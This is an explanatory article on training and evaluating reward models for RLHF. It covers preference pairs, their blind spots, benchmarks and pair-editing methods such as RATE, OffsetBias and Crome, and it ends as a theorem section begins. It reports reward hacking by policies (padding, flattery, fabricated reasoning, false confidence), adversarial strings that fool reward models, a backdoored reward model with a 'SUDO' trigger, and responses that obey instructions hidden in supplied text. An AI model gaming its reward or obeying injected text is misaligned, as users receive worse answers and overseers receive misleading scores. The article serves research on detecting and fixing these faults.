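# Training Reward Models on Edited, Corrected and Adversarial Response Pairs

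## How preference pairs shape a reward model, and where the model goes wrong

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score, which stands in for a person's judgement of how good the response is. Developers of large language models use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that shapes how a model answers people after it has learned to write. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer, so a reward model learns from a large collection of those choices. Each choice produces a preference pair, made up of two responses to the same prompt, with the chosen one labelled better and the rejected one worse.

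A preference label records which response won but not why. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that this was as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The second answer won, but it was correct, much longer and more careful in tone, and the label is equally consistent with each of these explanations. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) describes this as a general problem, since annotators weigh correctness, safety, politeness and other qualities together, but the model receives only their overall choice.

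A reward model can learn to score responses for length when its developers wanted it to score them for truth. More pairs of the same sort may not help, so researchers have begun to create pairs that target particular errors.

### From pairs to a policy

Liu and colleagues describe the usual pipeline as having three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers written by people. They then build the reward model by replacing a pretrained language model's output layer with a head that produces one number, and training the network on preference pairs. Last, they train the policy, the language model meant to produce high-scoring responses. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the high-scoring responses slightly more probable.

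Unchecked, this can carry the policy a long way from sensible text, so the objective includes a brake. Training maximises

average score − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and τ sets the strength of the penalty.

Best-of-N sampling saves compute by using the scores without training the policy. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system returns the top one. With either policy training or best-of-N, the user gets a response that the reward model scores highly, which may not be the one a person would have picked.

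### What one pair changes

Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The margin m of a pair is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, turns the margin into a probability:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

A margin of zero means even odds. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

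loss = −log σ(m)

The loss is 0.69 at a margin of zero. It falls to 0.20 at a margin of 1.5 and rises to 0.97 at −0.5, where the model scores the rejected response above the preferred one.

The loss depends only on the margin between the two responses' scores, so if every response to a prompt gained ten points, training would not correct the shift. Such shifts matter little for best-of-N but more when developers use scores to filter a dataset that spans many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, trained otherwise matched reward models with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. At the larger of their two sizes, the model without the target ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%). Yet the top 30% of responses by its scores had a mean rating 0.118 points lower than the other model's top 30%, on a scale from 0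 to 4.

To see what a single pair does, suppose the score is a weighted sum of features of the response:

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

Here φ lists the features and w their weights. The margin becomes m = w · d, where d is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's features. Fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu and colleagues point out. The gradient of the loss is −σ(−m) d, so one step of gradient descent with step size η changes the weights by

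η × σ(−m) × d

The difference d sets the direction of the change. A feature with the same value in both responses has a difference of zero, so its weight doesn't change. The factor σ(−m) sets the size of the change. It is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong outcome, so a pair the model already ranks correctly with confidence changes the weights very little.

A simple example is a reward model with two features, correctness and length, each either 0 or 1, with weights of 0.5 and 1.0 respectively. It scores a long wrong answer 1.0 and a short correct answer 0.5, which is the error its developers want to remove. The table shows one training step on each of three pairs, starting each time from these weights and using a step size of 1 (real step sizes are far smaller).

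| Pair | Margin before the step | Change in correctness weight | Change in length weight | Short correct answer's lead over long wrong one, after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair: chosen response correct and longer | 1.5 | +0.18 | +0.18 | −0.50 |
| Minimal edit: responses differ only in correctness | 0.5 | +0.38 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Rejected response wrong and longer | −0.5 | +0.62 | −0.62 | +0.74 |

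The ordinary pair raises both weights by the same amount, so the long wrong answer stays exactly half a point ahead no matter how many such pairs the developers add.

A minimal edit changes one property of a response and leaves the rest alone, so the whole update goes to the correctness weight. A second step on the same pair would put the short correct answer ahead. The length weight stays at 1.0, however, so a padded correct answer still scores one point higher than a plain correct one.

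The pair with the long wrong answer produces the largest update, because the model ranked its two answers in the wrong order, and that update changes both weights. Training on this pair alone overcorrects by the third step, when the length weight becomes negative and the model penalises length itself.

Work on real preference data supports the same conclusion. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) studies direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model, and shows that comparisons cannot identify any direction along which the compared responses do not differ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that, in practice, if every rejected response is obviously bad, a model may learn coarse lessons about format or refusal but nothing about subtle truthfulness.

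Real networks do not represent correctness and length separately. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) derive the same update for a reward model whose representation of text stays fixed while its scoring head learns. After a step on one pair, the score of any other response changes in proportion to how well that response's representation lines up with the difference between the pair's representations. This overlap can help the model generalize. In one experiment, reward models with a scoring head were trained on a handful of hand-written responses that agreed or disagreed with a statement, and they then ranked paraphrases of those responses perfectly. But if the representation of a correct answer overlaps with that of a detailed one, training on an edit to correctness will also shift the reward for detail.

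The two-weight example is only a guide to what a pair is likely to do, because training usually changes the representation as well, which adds terms that the simple formula leaves out. Even so, Razin and colleagues found that the formula's predictions held up in experiments where the whole network learned. Oprea and Bâra's results also hint at how much features interact. When they gave reward models explicit inputs for length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt, ranking quality rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Each feature had only a weak effect on its own, but their interactions mattered.

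### Reward hacking and unfamiliar responses

Reward hacking happens when a policy's reward-model score rises while the quality of its responses stalls or falls. A reward model can be accurate on average over its test pairs and still overrate a few kinds of response, and optimisation pushes the policy towards those. In Liu and colleagues' statistical account, what matters is the model's error on the responses the policy ends up producing, not its error on the responses people compared. Best-of-N has the same weakness, since a larger N makes it more likely that one of the samples exploits a mistake. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, groups the results into padding, flattery of the user's opinions, fabricated reasoning and general over-optimisation. It treats the exploitation of writing style, especially length, as the most common form.

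Some of these responses are out-of-distribution, meaning they are unlike the examples the reward model was trained on. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measured how far responses lay from ordinary ones in a reward model's internal representation. Responses that GPT-4 had flagged as reward-hacked lay much further out than the rest and formed a separate distribution. The long wrong answer in the worked example, by contrast, would look normal in any training set.

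### Classes of blind spot

A blind spot is a kind of response that the reward model consistently scores too high or too low. The errors reported in the literature on constructed pairs fall into seven classes, which overlap slightly.

The most familiar error is rewarding *surface style*, such as length, formatting, tone or confidence, where it does not make the response better. These features are spurious because they correlate with preferred responses in the data without causing the preference. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing wrong answers of about 180 words with correct ones of either 170 or 480 words. A model unaffected by length would pick the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older model did much better when the correct answer was long. Several newer ones, whose developers had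 curated the data against wordiness, did worse in that case, scoring the shorter wrong answers above the long correct ones. These deployed models show the same overshoot as the worked example. The models were also biased towards confidence, and accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer opened with an admission of doubt.

*Missed errors of content* are cases where a false claim, a wrong number or an invalid reasoning step barely lowers the score. The model lacks a feature it needs to detect the error, or gives that feature too little weight. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a Bradley–Terry model does not easily learn whether a mathematical answer is right, which requires checking it, and relies instead on how detailed the solution looks.

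A reward model can also fail to mark down a fluent, accurate response that doesn't address the prompt, a failure called *poor fit to the prompt*. *RRM* (2024) separates signals that depend on the prompt from context-free artefacts, which look equally good under any prompt. Ordinary pairs do little to teach a model this distinction, because both responses usually address the question.

Rewording can also change a reward model's scores. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. These transformations, such as paraphrasing text, adding typing errors or putting spaces around punctuation, should not change which response is better. Yet a conventionally trained reward model's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning. One transformation exposed a flaw in RewardBench.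 In its mathematics pairs, the correct solution always presented the final answer in one format and the wrong solution in another. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from above 95% to as low as 73%.

*Malformed text* errors are high scores for responses that no reader would accept as an answer. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for strings that the top model on RewardBench 2 would wrongly score highly. The gibberish they found had a mean score of 43.78, compared with 17.48 for GPT-5's answers and −3.42 for random tokens.

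*Exploits that appear only under optimisation* do not show up on a fixed set of test pairs. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a strong reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. Responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone, and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions dropped while multiple-choice accuracy held. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy shifted. Spurious features are correlated in the data, so penalising one pushed the policy towards another. The experiment covers one policy and one reward model, but the paper also proves that no score computed on a fixed test distribution can show whether a bias has disappeared or moved to another feature, even if the tester knows the true reward.

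The last class consists of *errors that the pair's maker and its labeller share*. Suppose a language model writes a correction that contains a false claim, and the same model, or a close relative, then labels the correction as better. Training on this pair teaches the reward model the error, and a test with the same judge will not reveal it. Liu and colleagues warn that bias or overconfidence in an AI judge can distort the whole training objective. An adversarial search can also miss a bad response that all its reward models overrate. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this limitation of their method, Adv-RM, in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*.

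### Three ways of making pairs

Editing uses a language model to change one property of a response, such as its factual accuracy, while keeping everything else the same. The original and edited versions form a pair that isolates that property. Crome, a method from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), applies this approach to individual aspects of quality.

A corrector, either a person or a model, rewrites a flawed response into a better one, which becomes the chosen response of a pair. The flaws can then be ones that a policy actually produces, but the rewrite may also differ from the original in length, tone or other traces of the corrector.

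Adversarial search looks for bad responses that the reward model scores high, or good ones that it scores low. Each response found goes into a new pair with the correct label. These pairs tend to have a negative margin, like the pair with the long wrong answer in the worked example, and so a strong effect on the weights.

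## Finding out which errors a reward model makes

In the worked example, training on a pair with a long wrong answer pushed the length weight down. The same pair would push that weight down even if it started at zero, so a developer who trains against a length bias the model doesn't have will create the opposite bias. Developers therefore need to know which errors their own reward model makes before they build any pairs.

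### Why a correlation is not enough

Comparing a reward model's average score on long responses with its average on short ones can make the model seem to reward length when it doesn't, because the long responses may be correct more often. Suppose a model gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for length. If 80 of 100 long answers are correct and 40 of 100 short ones are, the long answers average 0.8 and the short ones 0.4. The 0.4-point gap comes entirely from correctness, and padding any answer would leave its score unchanged.

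*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses rewritten responses to estimate the causal effect of an attribute such as length, meaning the average change in score if a response were longer but otherwise the same. A single rewrite is not enough to isolate this effect, because language models also tidy text as they rewrite it. GPT-4o, the rewriter in these experiments, corrected typing errors even when told to change only the target attribute. If a developer compares the scores before and after a language model lengthens a response, the difference therefore includes the effect of the tidying as well as the effect of length.

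RATE deals with this by rewriting twice:

1. Label each response according to whether it has the attribute.
2. Have a language model rewrite the response to reverse the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Have it rewrite the result to restore the attribute.
4. Score the two rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it. The original's score plays no part.
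5. Average these differences over all the responses.

Reber and colleagues tried this on film reviews. The attribute was whether a review starts with a vowel, which should have no effect. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. The table gives the scores for two of the reviews.

| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Vowel effect, original against rewrite | Vowel effect, rewrite against rewrite |
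|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

Comparing the two originals suggests that opening with a vowel lowers the score by 2.4 points. With a single rewrite, the average effect falls to 1.0, which is still wrong because GPT-4o also cleaned up the first review when it changed the opening. With two rewrites, both versions of that review are clean, and the average effect is only −0.05.

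The cancellation depends on two assumptions. Write the score as f(attribute, fixed features) + g(side changes), where the side changes are whatever the rewriter alters by accident. For a response that has the attribute, the second rewrite's score minus the first's is

f(with) − f(without) + g(second side changes) − g(first side changes)

The last two terms cancel on average if the side changes follow the same distribution in both directions. Writing the score as a sum also assumes that the side changes' effect on the score doesn't depend on the attribute. Either assumption can fail. For example, a rewriter that adds caveats whenever it lengthens a response and cuts them whenever it shortens one makes different side changes in each direction, so RATE's estimate of the effect of length would include the effect of the caveats.

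RATE performed well in the tests with a known answer. As the share of misspelt words rose, the simple comparison and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for vowels, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. In a second test, Reber and colleagues used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. RATE's estimate of the effect of length stayed the same, while the single-rewrite estimate gradually fell.

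Simple averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did on leading reward models of the time. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of using simple averages. NCSOFT had designed one of the models to correct several supposed biases in another, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, the improvement on length was smaller than it looked, and the correction may have accidentally penalised complexity.

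Length bias is sometimes real, though. Fein and colleagues found biases toward both longer and shorter answers, even with answer lengths fixed in advance. An estimate of length bias from one reward model is therefore a poor guide to another's.

Adding an attribute to responses that lack it may also change the score by a different amount than removing it from responses that have it, and RATE estimates the two effects separately. A developer who plans to pad short rejected responses needs the estimate for adding length. The method is cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. But someone has to name the attribute first, and read the rewrites to judge whether they changed it properly.

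### Tests for particular blind spots

Researchers can use several existing tests to check for errors they already suspect. reWordBench, whose transformations sharply lowered accuracy in the previous section, tests sensitivity to rewording. Wu and colleagues apply nearly all of the transformations to both responses in a pair. Stray quotation marks around one response would be a fair reason to mark it down, but quotation marks around both should not change the ranking. Some transformations imitate everyday noise, such as speech-recognition mistakes. Others are deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "# bad" after each line of correct code and "# good" after each line of faulty code.

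The drops affected both large and small models. Seven classifiers were tested, and for 18 of the 28 transformations, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate. The best reward model on clean text may therefore not be the best on messier text.

The content errors a reward model misses are easier to isolate when both responses come from the same model. Older tests often paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's, and a reward model could pass by recognising the strong model's style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) mostly used GPT-4o to write both responses in *RM-Bench*. For chat questions, they prompted it to insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and human annotators checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled several solutions and kept one correct and one incorrect.

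Changing one word can make a response wrong but barely change its score. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct account of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong account.

RM-Bench also presents each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each version of the correct response with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the three easy comparisons, the wrong response has it in the three hard ones, and the styles match in the other three. Comparing a reward model's accuracy across the three groups separates a preference for style from a failure to detect errors.

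Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average when the test came out in October 2024. It ranked 89.0% of easy pairs correctly, 74.7% of matched pairs and 46.6% of hard ones. It was therefore swayed by style, and it also missed a quarter of the errors when style gave no misleading cue. On hard mathematics pairs its accuracy was 28.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the reverse preference, with 57.5% on easy pairs and 69.4% on hard ones. Training on pairs that penalise elaborate style would help the Skywork model but make SOLAR worse.

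*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a broad test that uses new prompts collected from people rather than prompts from existing evaluations. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes it as 1,865 cases in six subsets, covering factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Outside the ties subset, each case has one chosen response and three rejected ones, so random guessing scores 25%.

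Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. More recently, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports 87.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 83.0% for a smaller, related model with four billion parameters. Beaver-7B, a reward model trained for safety, scored 27.8%. The subset scores are more useful than the total for choosing training pairs, because a model that misses false claims needs different training from one that overlooks instructions.

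Formal proofs allow a test with no disputed labels, because a computer can check whether each proof is correct. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) contains 250 pairs of correct and incorrect proofs of olympiad-level problems, written in Lean 4, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 helped produce the incorrect proofs by five methods, with 50 pairs for each. The table shows the percentage of pairs that four models ranked correctly. Selene and CompassJudger are trained to judge responses, while DeepSeek-Prover is trained to write proofs.

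| How the incorrect proof goes wrong | Claude Opus 4.5 | Selene-1-70B | CompassJudger-14B | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small change to a correct proof | 46 | 44 | 28 | 16 |
| Comments defend the faulty reasoning | 52 | 44 | 34 | 24 |
| Python code replaces the Lean proof | 72 | 96 | 100 | 48 |
| Typical mistakes of proof-writing models | 50 | 18 | 12 | 20 |
| Long, sophisticated-looking and wrong | 60 | 20 | 2 | 10 |

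A pair counts only if the model picks the correct proof in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. CompassJudger detected every response in the wrong language, which is a failure to fit the prompt, but it almost never detected that a long proof was wrong. Its overall score of 35.2% does not show this difference.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score, 59.8%, but it may have had an advantage on errors that it generated itself. Being good at writing proofs did not make models good at judging them. Ulusan and colleagues attribute this partly to training only on correct proofs.

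All these tests compare responses. In reinforcement learning, the reward model also scores single responses, some of them quite unlike any in a set of pairs. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, study a reward model that checks answers to questions about images against a list of criteria. They used ordinary responses to 1,000 test questions and constructed 1,000 abnormal ones, 250 of each of four kinds: responses that never state a final answer, irrelevant responses, wrong but plausible responses, and attacks designed to fool the reward model.

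The full system had 95.0% accuracy on ordinary responses. It gave undeserved credit to 11.5% of the responses with no final answer, 1.5% of the irrelevant ones, 5.6% of the plausible ones and 18.0% of the attacks.

Yu and colleagues then removed the program that checks extracted answers exactly, leaving the language model to judge everything. Accuracy on ordinary responses rose slightly to 95.3%, but the rate of undeserved credit rose to 15.1% for missing answers and 21.2% for attacks. A developer who compared the two versions only on ordinary responses would have chosen the one that is easier to exploit.

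### When nobody knows what to look for

Each of these tests looks for an error that someone already suspects, but a reward model may also make errors that nobody has thought of. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to suggest, in a sentence, a behaviour that might explain why a reward model scored one response higher than another. A second language model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it. Suggestions that pass both checks become preferred examples for training the explainer further.

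Requiring both checks gives some of the protection that RATE gets from its second rewrite. If the editor polishes every response, the polishing can raise the score when the behaviour is added, but it will also tend to raise the score when the behaviour is removed, so the explanation fails the removal check. The requirement is hard to meet, and no explainer reached 50% on any of the three reward models. On one of them, 48.4% of the best explainer's suggestions passed both checks, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's. Even an explanation that passes needs further testing, because if irrelevant edits moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of useless suggestions would pass by luck.

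He and colleagues examined 50 response pairs scored by a model called RM-Mistral-7B and identified six suspicious patterns in its scores. The model tended to reward responses that were padded, used polished language, repeated the user's own context, widened the question's scope, used more forceful wording or attached a numerical confidence range. One example of the last pattern adds a claim of "roughly 80–90% confidence" to the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy".

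The rewrites cannot show whether such a habit is a fault. A confidence range, for example, is valuable only if evidence supports it. He and colleagues used a language model to pick out the behaviours that looked unrelated to quality, which again creates a risk that the pair's maker and its judge share the same errors.

They then tested the diagnosis by adding the suspicious behaviours to rejected responses and retraining. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on identifying these behaviours. For the strongest of the three reward models, the targeted data raised accuracy only 0.4 points more than ordinary data did.

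*Preference Instability in Reward Models* examines a reward model's internal activity using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents this activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The study starts with pairs that a reward model ranks correctly and looks for changes that reverse the ranking without altering which response is better.

One method finds the words the score is most sensitive to, has GPT-4o replace them with near-synonyms, and repeats until the ranking flips. Another appends a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. A third uses a poisoned reward model, whose preferences reverse when the word "SUDO" appears in the prompt.

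The researchers trained a classifier to tell the flipped pairs from ordinary ones. For paraphrases that flipped Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on a set of safety conversations, the classifier was right 94.6% of the time with the sparse features, but was at chance (50.9%) with the raw internal activity. The fragility can therefore be detected, but it is hard to find in the raw activity.

For injected phrases, the features also identify the words that cause the error, which a developer could use to write new pairs. For paraphrases, the signal is more diffuse. A learned correction to the score restored the correct ranking for 81.3% of the pairs with injected phrases but only 20.5% of the paraphrased pairs, and it changed performance on RewardBench 2 very little.

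The method is limited in finding unknown errors because the classifier learns from examples of flips, so somebody must first know how to cause them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* does find that the classifier also works on unseen variants of the same kinds of flips. Some of the flips may not be errors, since a reader might reasonably trust an answer less if it ends with a warning that it may be misleading.

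### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

Developers rely on accuracy on response pairs because training a policy against every candidate reward model would be expensive. The evidence that this accuracy predicts training results is mixed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

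Liu, Yao and colleagues studied four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series and the policies its developers had trained against them with PPO. They compared the reward models' benchmark scores with the policies' results on mathematics, code and safety tasks. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench, but neither was statistically significant with so few reward models. Malik and colleagues report a high correlation for RewardBench 2. Ulusan and colleagues leave open whether such a correlation exists for formal proofs.

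A reward model can be more useful than another despite lower benchmark accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained one with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. It was 3.1 points less accurate than the conventionally trained model on the original RewardBench chat pairs, but 4.3 points more accurate on the transformed pairs. A language-model judge preferred the penalised model's results, in up to 59% of comparisons, when each model selected the best of 64 responses or supplied the chosen responses for further training.

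One reason for the mismatch is that accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin. A reward model that scores the better response 0.01 higher is counted as equally accurate as one that scores it 10 higher, but the two can give a policy very different incentives. Wu and colleagues also found transformations that barely affected the rankings but changed the scores drastically, which could make reinforcement learning unstable.

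Accuracy also gives little weight to rare errors, which are the ones that optimisation selects for. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses contain a flaw that makes the reward model score them above all others. Only about 2% of random pairs include such a response, so the flaw can lower pairwise accuracy by at most two points. But a batch of 64 responses has a 47% chance of containing at least one, and whenever it does, best-of-64 sampling will return a flawed response.

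## Editing one aspect of a response's quality

If a reward model scores a wrong account of Schrödinger's cat as highly as a correct one, it needs training pairs that differ only in accuracy. Ordinary preference data contains few such pairs, because two independently written responses differ in many ways. A language model can create them by editing responses, but only if it changes accuracy without also changing length, tone or vocabulary.

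### Writing wrong responses that look good

An earlier approach did not try to hold the rest of the response fixed. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) wanted rejected responses that were wrong but more appealing than the chosen ones. They first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that showed a particular bias, such as excessive length, but struggled to get answers that were hard enough to judge. Asking for particular errors worked better, and they settled on two methods.

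In the off-topic method, GPT-4 rewrites an instruction into a similar one that asks for something different, then answers the new instruction. The answer to the original instruction comes from GPT-3.5, a weaker model, or from the source dataset. Both answers are paired with the original instruction, with the plainer on-topic answer as the chosen response and GPT-4's fuller off-topic answer as the rejected one. A separate call to GPT-4 checks that the two instructions ask for different things.

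In the erroneous-response method, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus writes an answer with one of five faults: a false fact, an incomplete answer, irrelevant material, a missing part, or a departure from the instruction. The prompt for false facts includes a sample answer that describes the kookaburra sensibly but calls it native to Korea. GPT-4 then checks that the new answer is wrong, and the answer already in the dataset becomes the chosen response.

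Park and colleagues discarded pairs as too easy if both GPT-3.5 and a judge model trained on ordinary preferences ranked them correctly. This filter and the quality checks together removed about 60% of the pairs. Of the 8,504 left, 3,062 contained an off-topic response and 5,442 contained an erroneous one.

To test the result, the researchers built EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 handmade cases in which the bad response has one of six features that can make it look better than it is. They took an existing reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, trained a second version on some of its original data plus the new pairs, and merged the weights of the two. The table shows how many cases each model ranked correctly, calculated from the published percentages.

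| What makes the bad response attractive | Cases | Original model | With OffsetBias pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is longer | 17 | 7 | 14 |
| It has specific details, such as figures or citations | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| It invents content when the prompt leaves out a text it refers to | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| It continues a supplied text instead of following the instruction | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| It obeys an instruction found inside a supplied text | 12 | 7 | 10 |
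| It repeats familiar knowledge that does not fit the instruction | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| All cases | 80 | 57 | 62 |

The pairs largely fixed the length bias, but the model lost four of the 12 familiar-knowledge cases. Changes of one case are not meaningful in groups this small. Park and colleagues suggest that their methods may not cover every kind of bias, because they specified the errors and let GPT-4 supply the attractive features.

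On RewardBench, accuracy on the Chat-Hard subset rose from 65.1% to 80.7%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 97.2%. Part of the Chat-Hard gain probably occurred because the training pairs resemble the test. Most of Chat-Hard comes from LLMBar, a set of pairs in which many of the bad responses look polished but stray from the instruction. Park and colleagues had adapted their off-topic method from the one used to build part of LLMBar. When they trained a judge model without the off-topic pairs, its LLMBar accuracy fell from 81.4% to 67.2%.

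GPT-4 wrote most of the rejected responses, while a variety of models wrote the chosen ones. A reward model can therefore lower its loss by penalising GPT-4's style, which is an editor artefact. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the improvement. They also warn that counterexamples introduce a bias in the opposite direction, so developers should combine them with other preference data.

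### How Crome edits a response

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, starts from a response that already exists and changes one attribute of it. A developer doesn't have to name the spurious features in advance, because the edits concern only the qualities that ought to matter. For each pair in the original data, the procedure is:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the prompt and both responses and names five attributes of a good answer to that prompt, such as accuracy or clarity. For each attribute it lists five things that a response could do to raise or lower it.
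2. It rewrites the chosen response to make one attribute much worse, and repeats this for each of the five. The original is the chosen response of each new pair and the degraded version is the rejected one.
3. It rewrites the rejected response to make one attribute much better, again five times. Here the upgraded version is the chosen response and the original is the rejected one.
4. A language model compares each edit with its original. The edit passes only if the target attribute has clearly changed and everything else has stayed the same.
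5. A baseline reward model, trained on the original data alone, scores the new pairs, and the developer drops the ones it already ranks correctly with confidence.

Editing some responses to make them worse and others to make them better has an advantage over the OffsetBias recipe. The editor's habits then appear in the rejected response of some pairs and the chosen response of others, so a reward model gains little from learning to detect them, provided that similar numbers of both kinds of pair remain after filtering.

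The filter works on probabilities. Let p be the baseline's probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one. Crome keeps the pair only if

|p − 1| > 0.2

so it drops any pair where the baseline gives the right outcome a probability of 80% or more. That corresponds to a margin of at least log 4, or about 1.39. The filter therefore removes the pairs that would have taught the baseline least (it also concentrates labelling errors, because a sound baseline will disagree with a wrong label).

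The original data was UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 preference pairs. Adding edits and tie pairs expanded the dataset to 21 times its original size, and checking and filtering cut it back to about 3.5 times. Generating about 600,000 responses cost about $120, compared with about $300 in computing to train one reward model.

### An edit that works and one that fails

The paper includes a full set of edits for the request "Can you provide a table showing two potential causes for global warming?" The chosen response is 135 words long and has an introductory line, a table that explains greenhouse gas emissions and changes in land use, and a closing note that global warming has many causes.

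The accuracy edit keeps this structure but makes the science wrong. Greenhouse gases now "make the sky brighter" instead of "trap heat in the atmosphere", and cleared land "becomes smoother". The closing note calls global warming a simple issue with one major cause. The edited response is 123 words long and looks much like the original, but it drops technical terms such as "albedo".

The completeness edit deletes the contents of both description cells, leaving an introduction, a table with two headings and two empty cells, and the closing note, 55 words in all. The edited response is certainly less complete, but it is also less than half as long, so a reward model could rank the pair correctly by counting words. The language model that checked the edits still passed the edit.

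The conciseness edit pads the response to about 218 words. It also passed, although Crome is not supposed to change features like length.

The table shows how one training step on each pair, with a step size of 1, would change the two-weight reward model from the earlier example. The model starts with weights of 0.5 for quality and 1.0 for length. Length is now measured as a fraction of the original's 135 words. The accuracy and completeness edits lower quality from 1 to 0, while the conciseness edit changes only length.

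| Edit to the chosen response | Words | Margin | Change in quality weight | Change in length weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect edit (imaginary) | 135 | 0.50 | +0.38 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 123 | 0.59 | +0.36 | +0.03 |
| Completeness | 55 | 1.09 | +0.25 | +0.15 |
| Conciseness | 218 | −0.61 | 0 | −0.40 |

The accuracy edit comes close to the ideal. The reward model learns less about quality from the completeness edit, which also strengthens an already excessive length bias. Crome's filter would not remove the completeness edit, because this reward model assigns the right outcome a probability of only 75%. The padded response lowers the length weight, so the net effect on that weight depends on the mix of edits a prompt receives. In this example, four of the five degraded versions are shorter than the original and one is longer.

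The example has another flaw, which comparing the two versions would not reveal. The original response claims that land reflects less sunlight once forests are cleared, when cleared land usually reflects more. It is still labeled the accurate response in the accuracy pair. An edit can establish that one response is worse than another without establishing that the better one is true.

Comparing word counts before and after the edit would have caught the empty table. He et al. use a finer scale to grade the edits with which they explain reward-model scores, from 1 for a failed or heavily altered rewrite to 10 for a clean minimal edit. They use two language models as judges to depend less on either, though one of them, GPT-5-mini, also writes the edits.

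Fixed rules can also keep edits under control. *DynaCF* (2026) changes surface cues in the chosen response by simple substitutions and keeps only versions that stay close to the original. For mathematics and code, the edited versions must also keep the numbers and other key elements. Fixed rules suit changes of style, but it's hard to think of one that could insert a plausible false claim into any given paragraph.

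### A theorem that assumes perfect edits

The first version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, from June 2025, contains a theorem about why such edits should work. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 leaves the theorem out and lists formal guarantees as future work. The theorem's assumptions still show what the edits would have to achieve.

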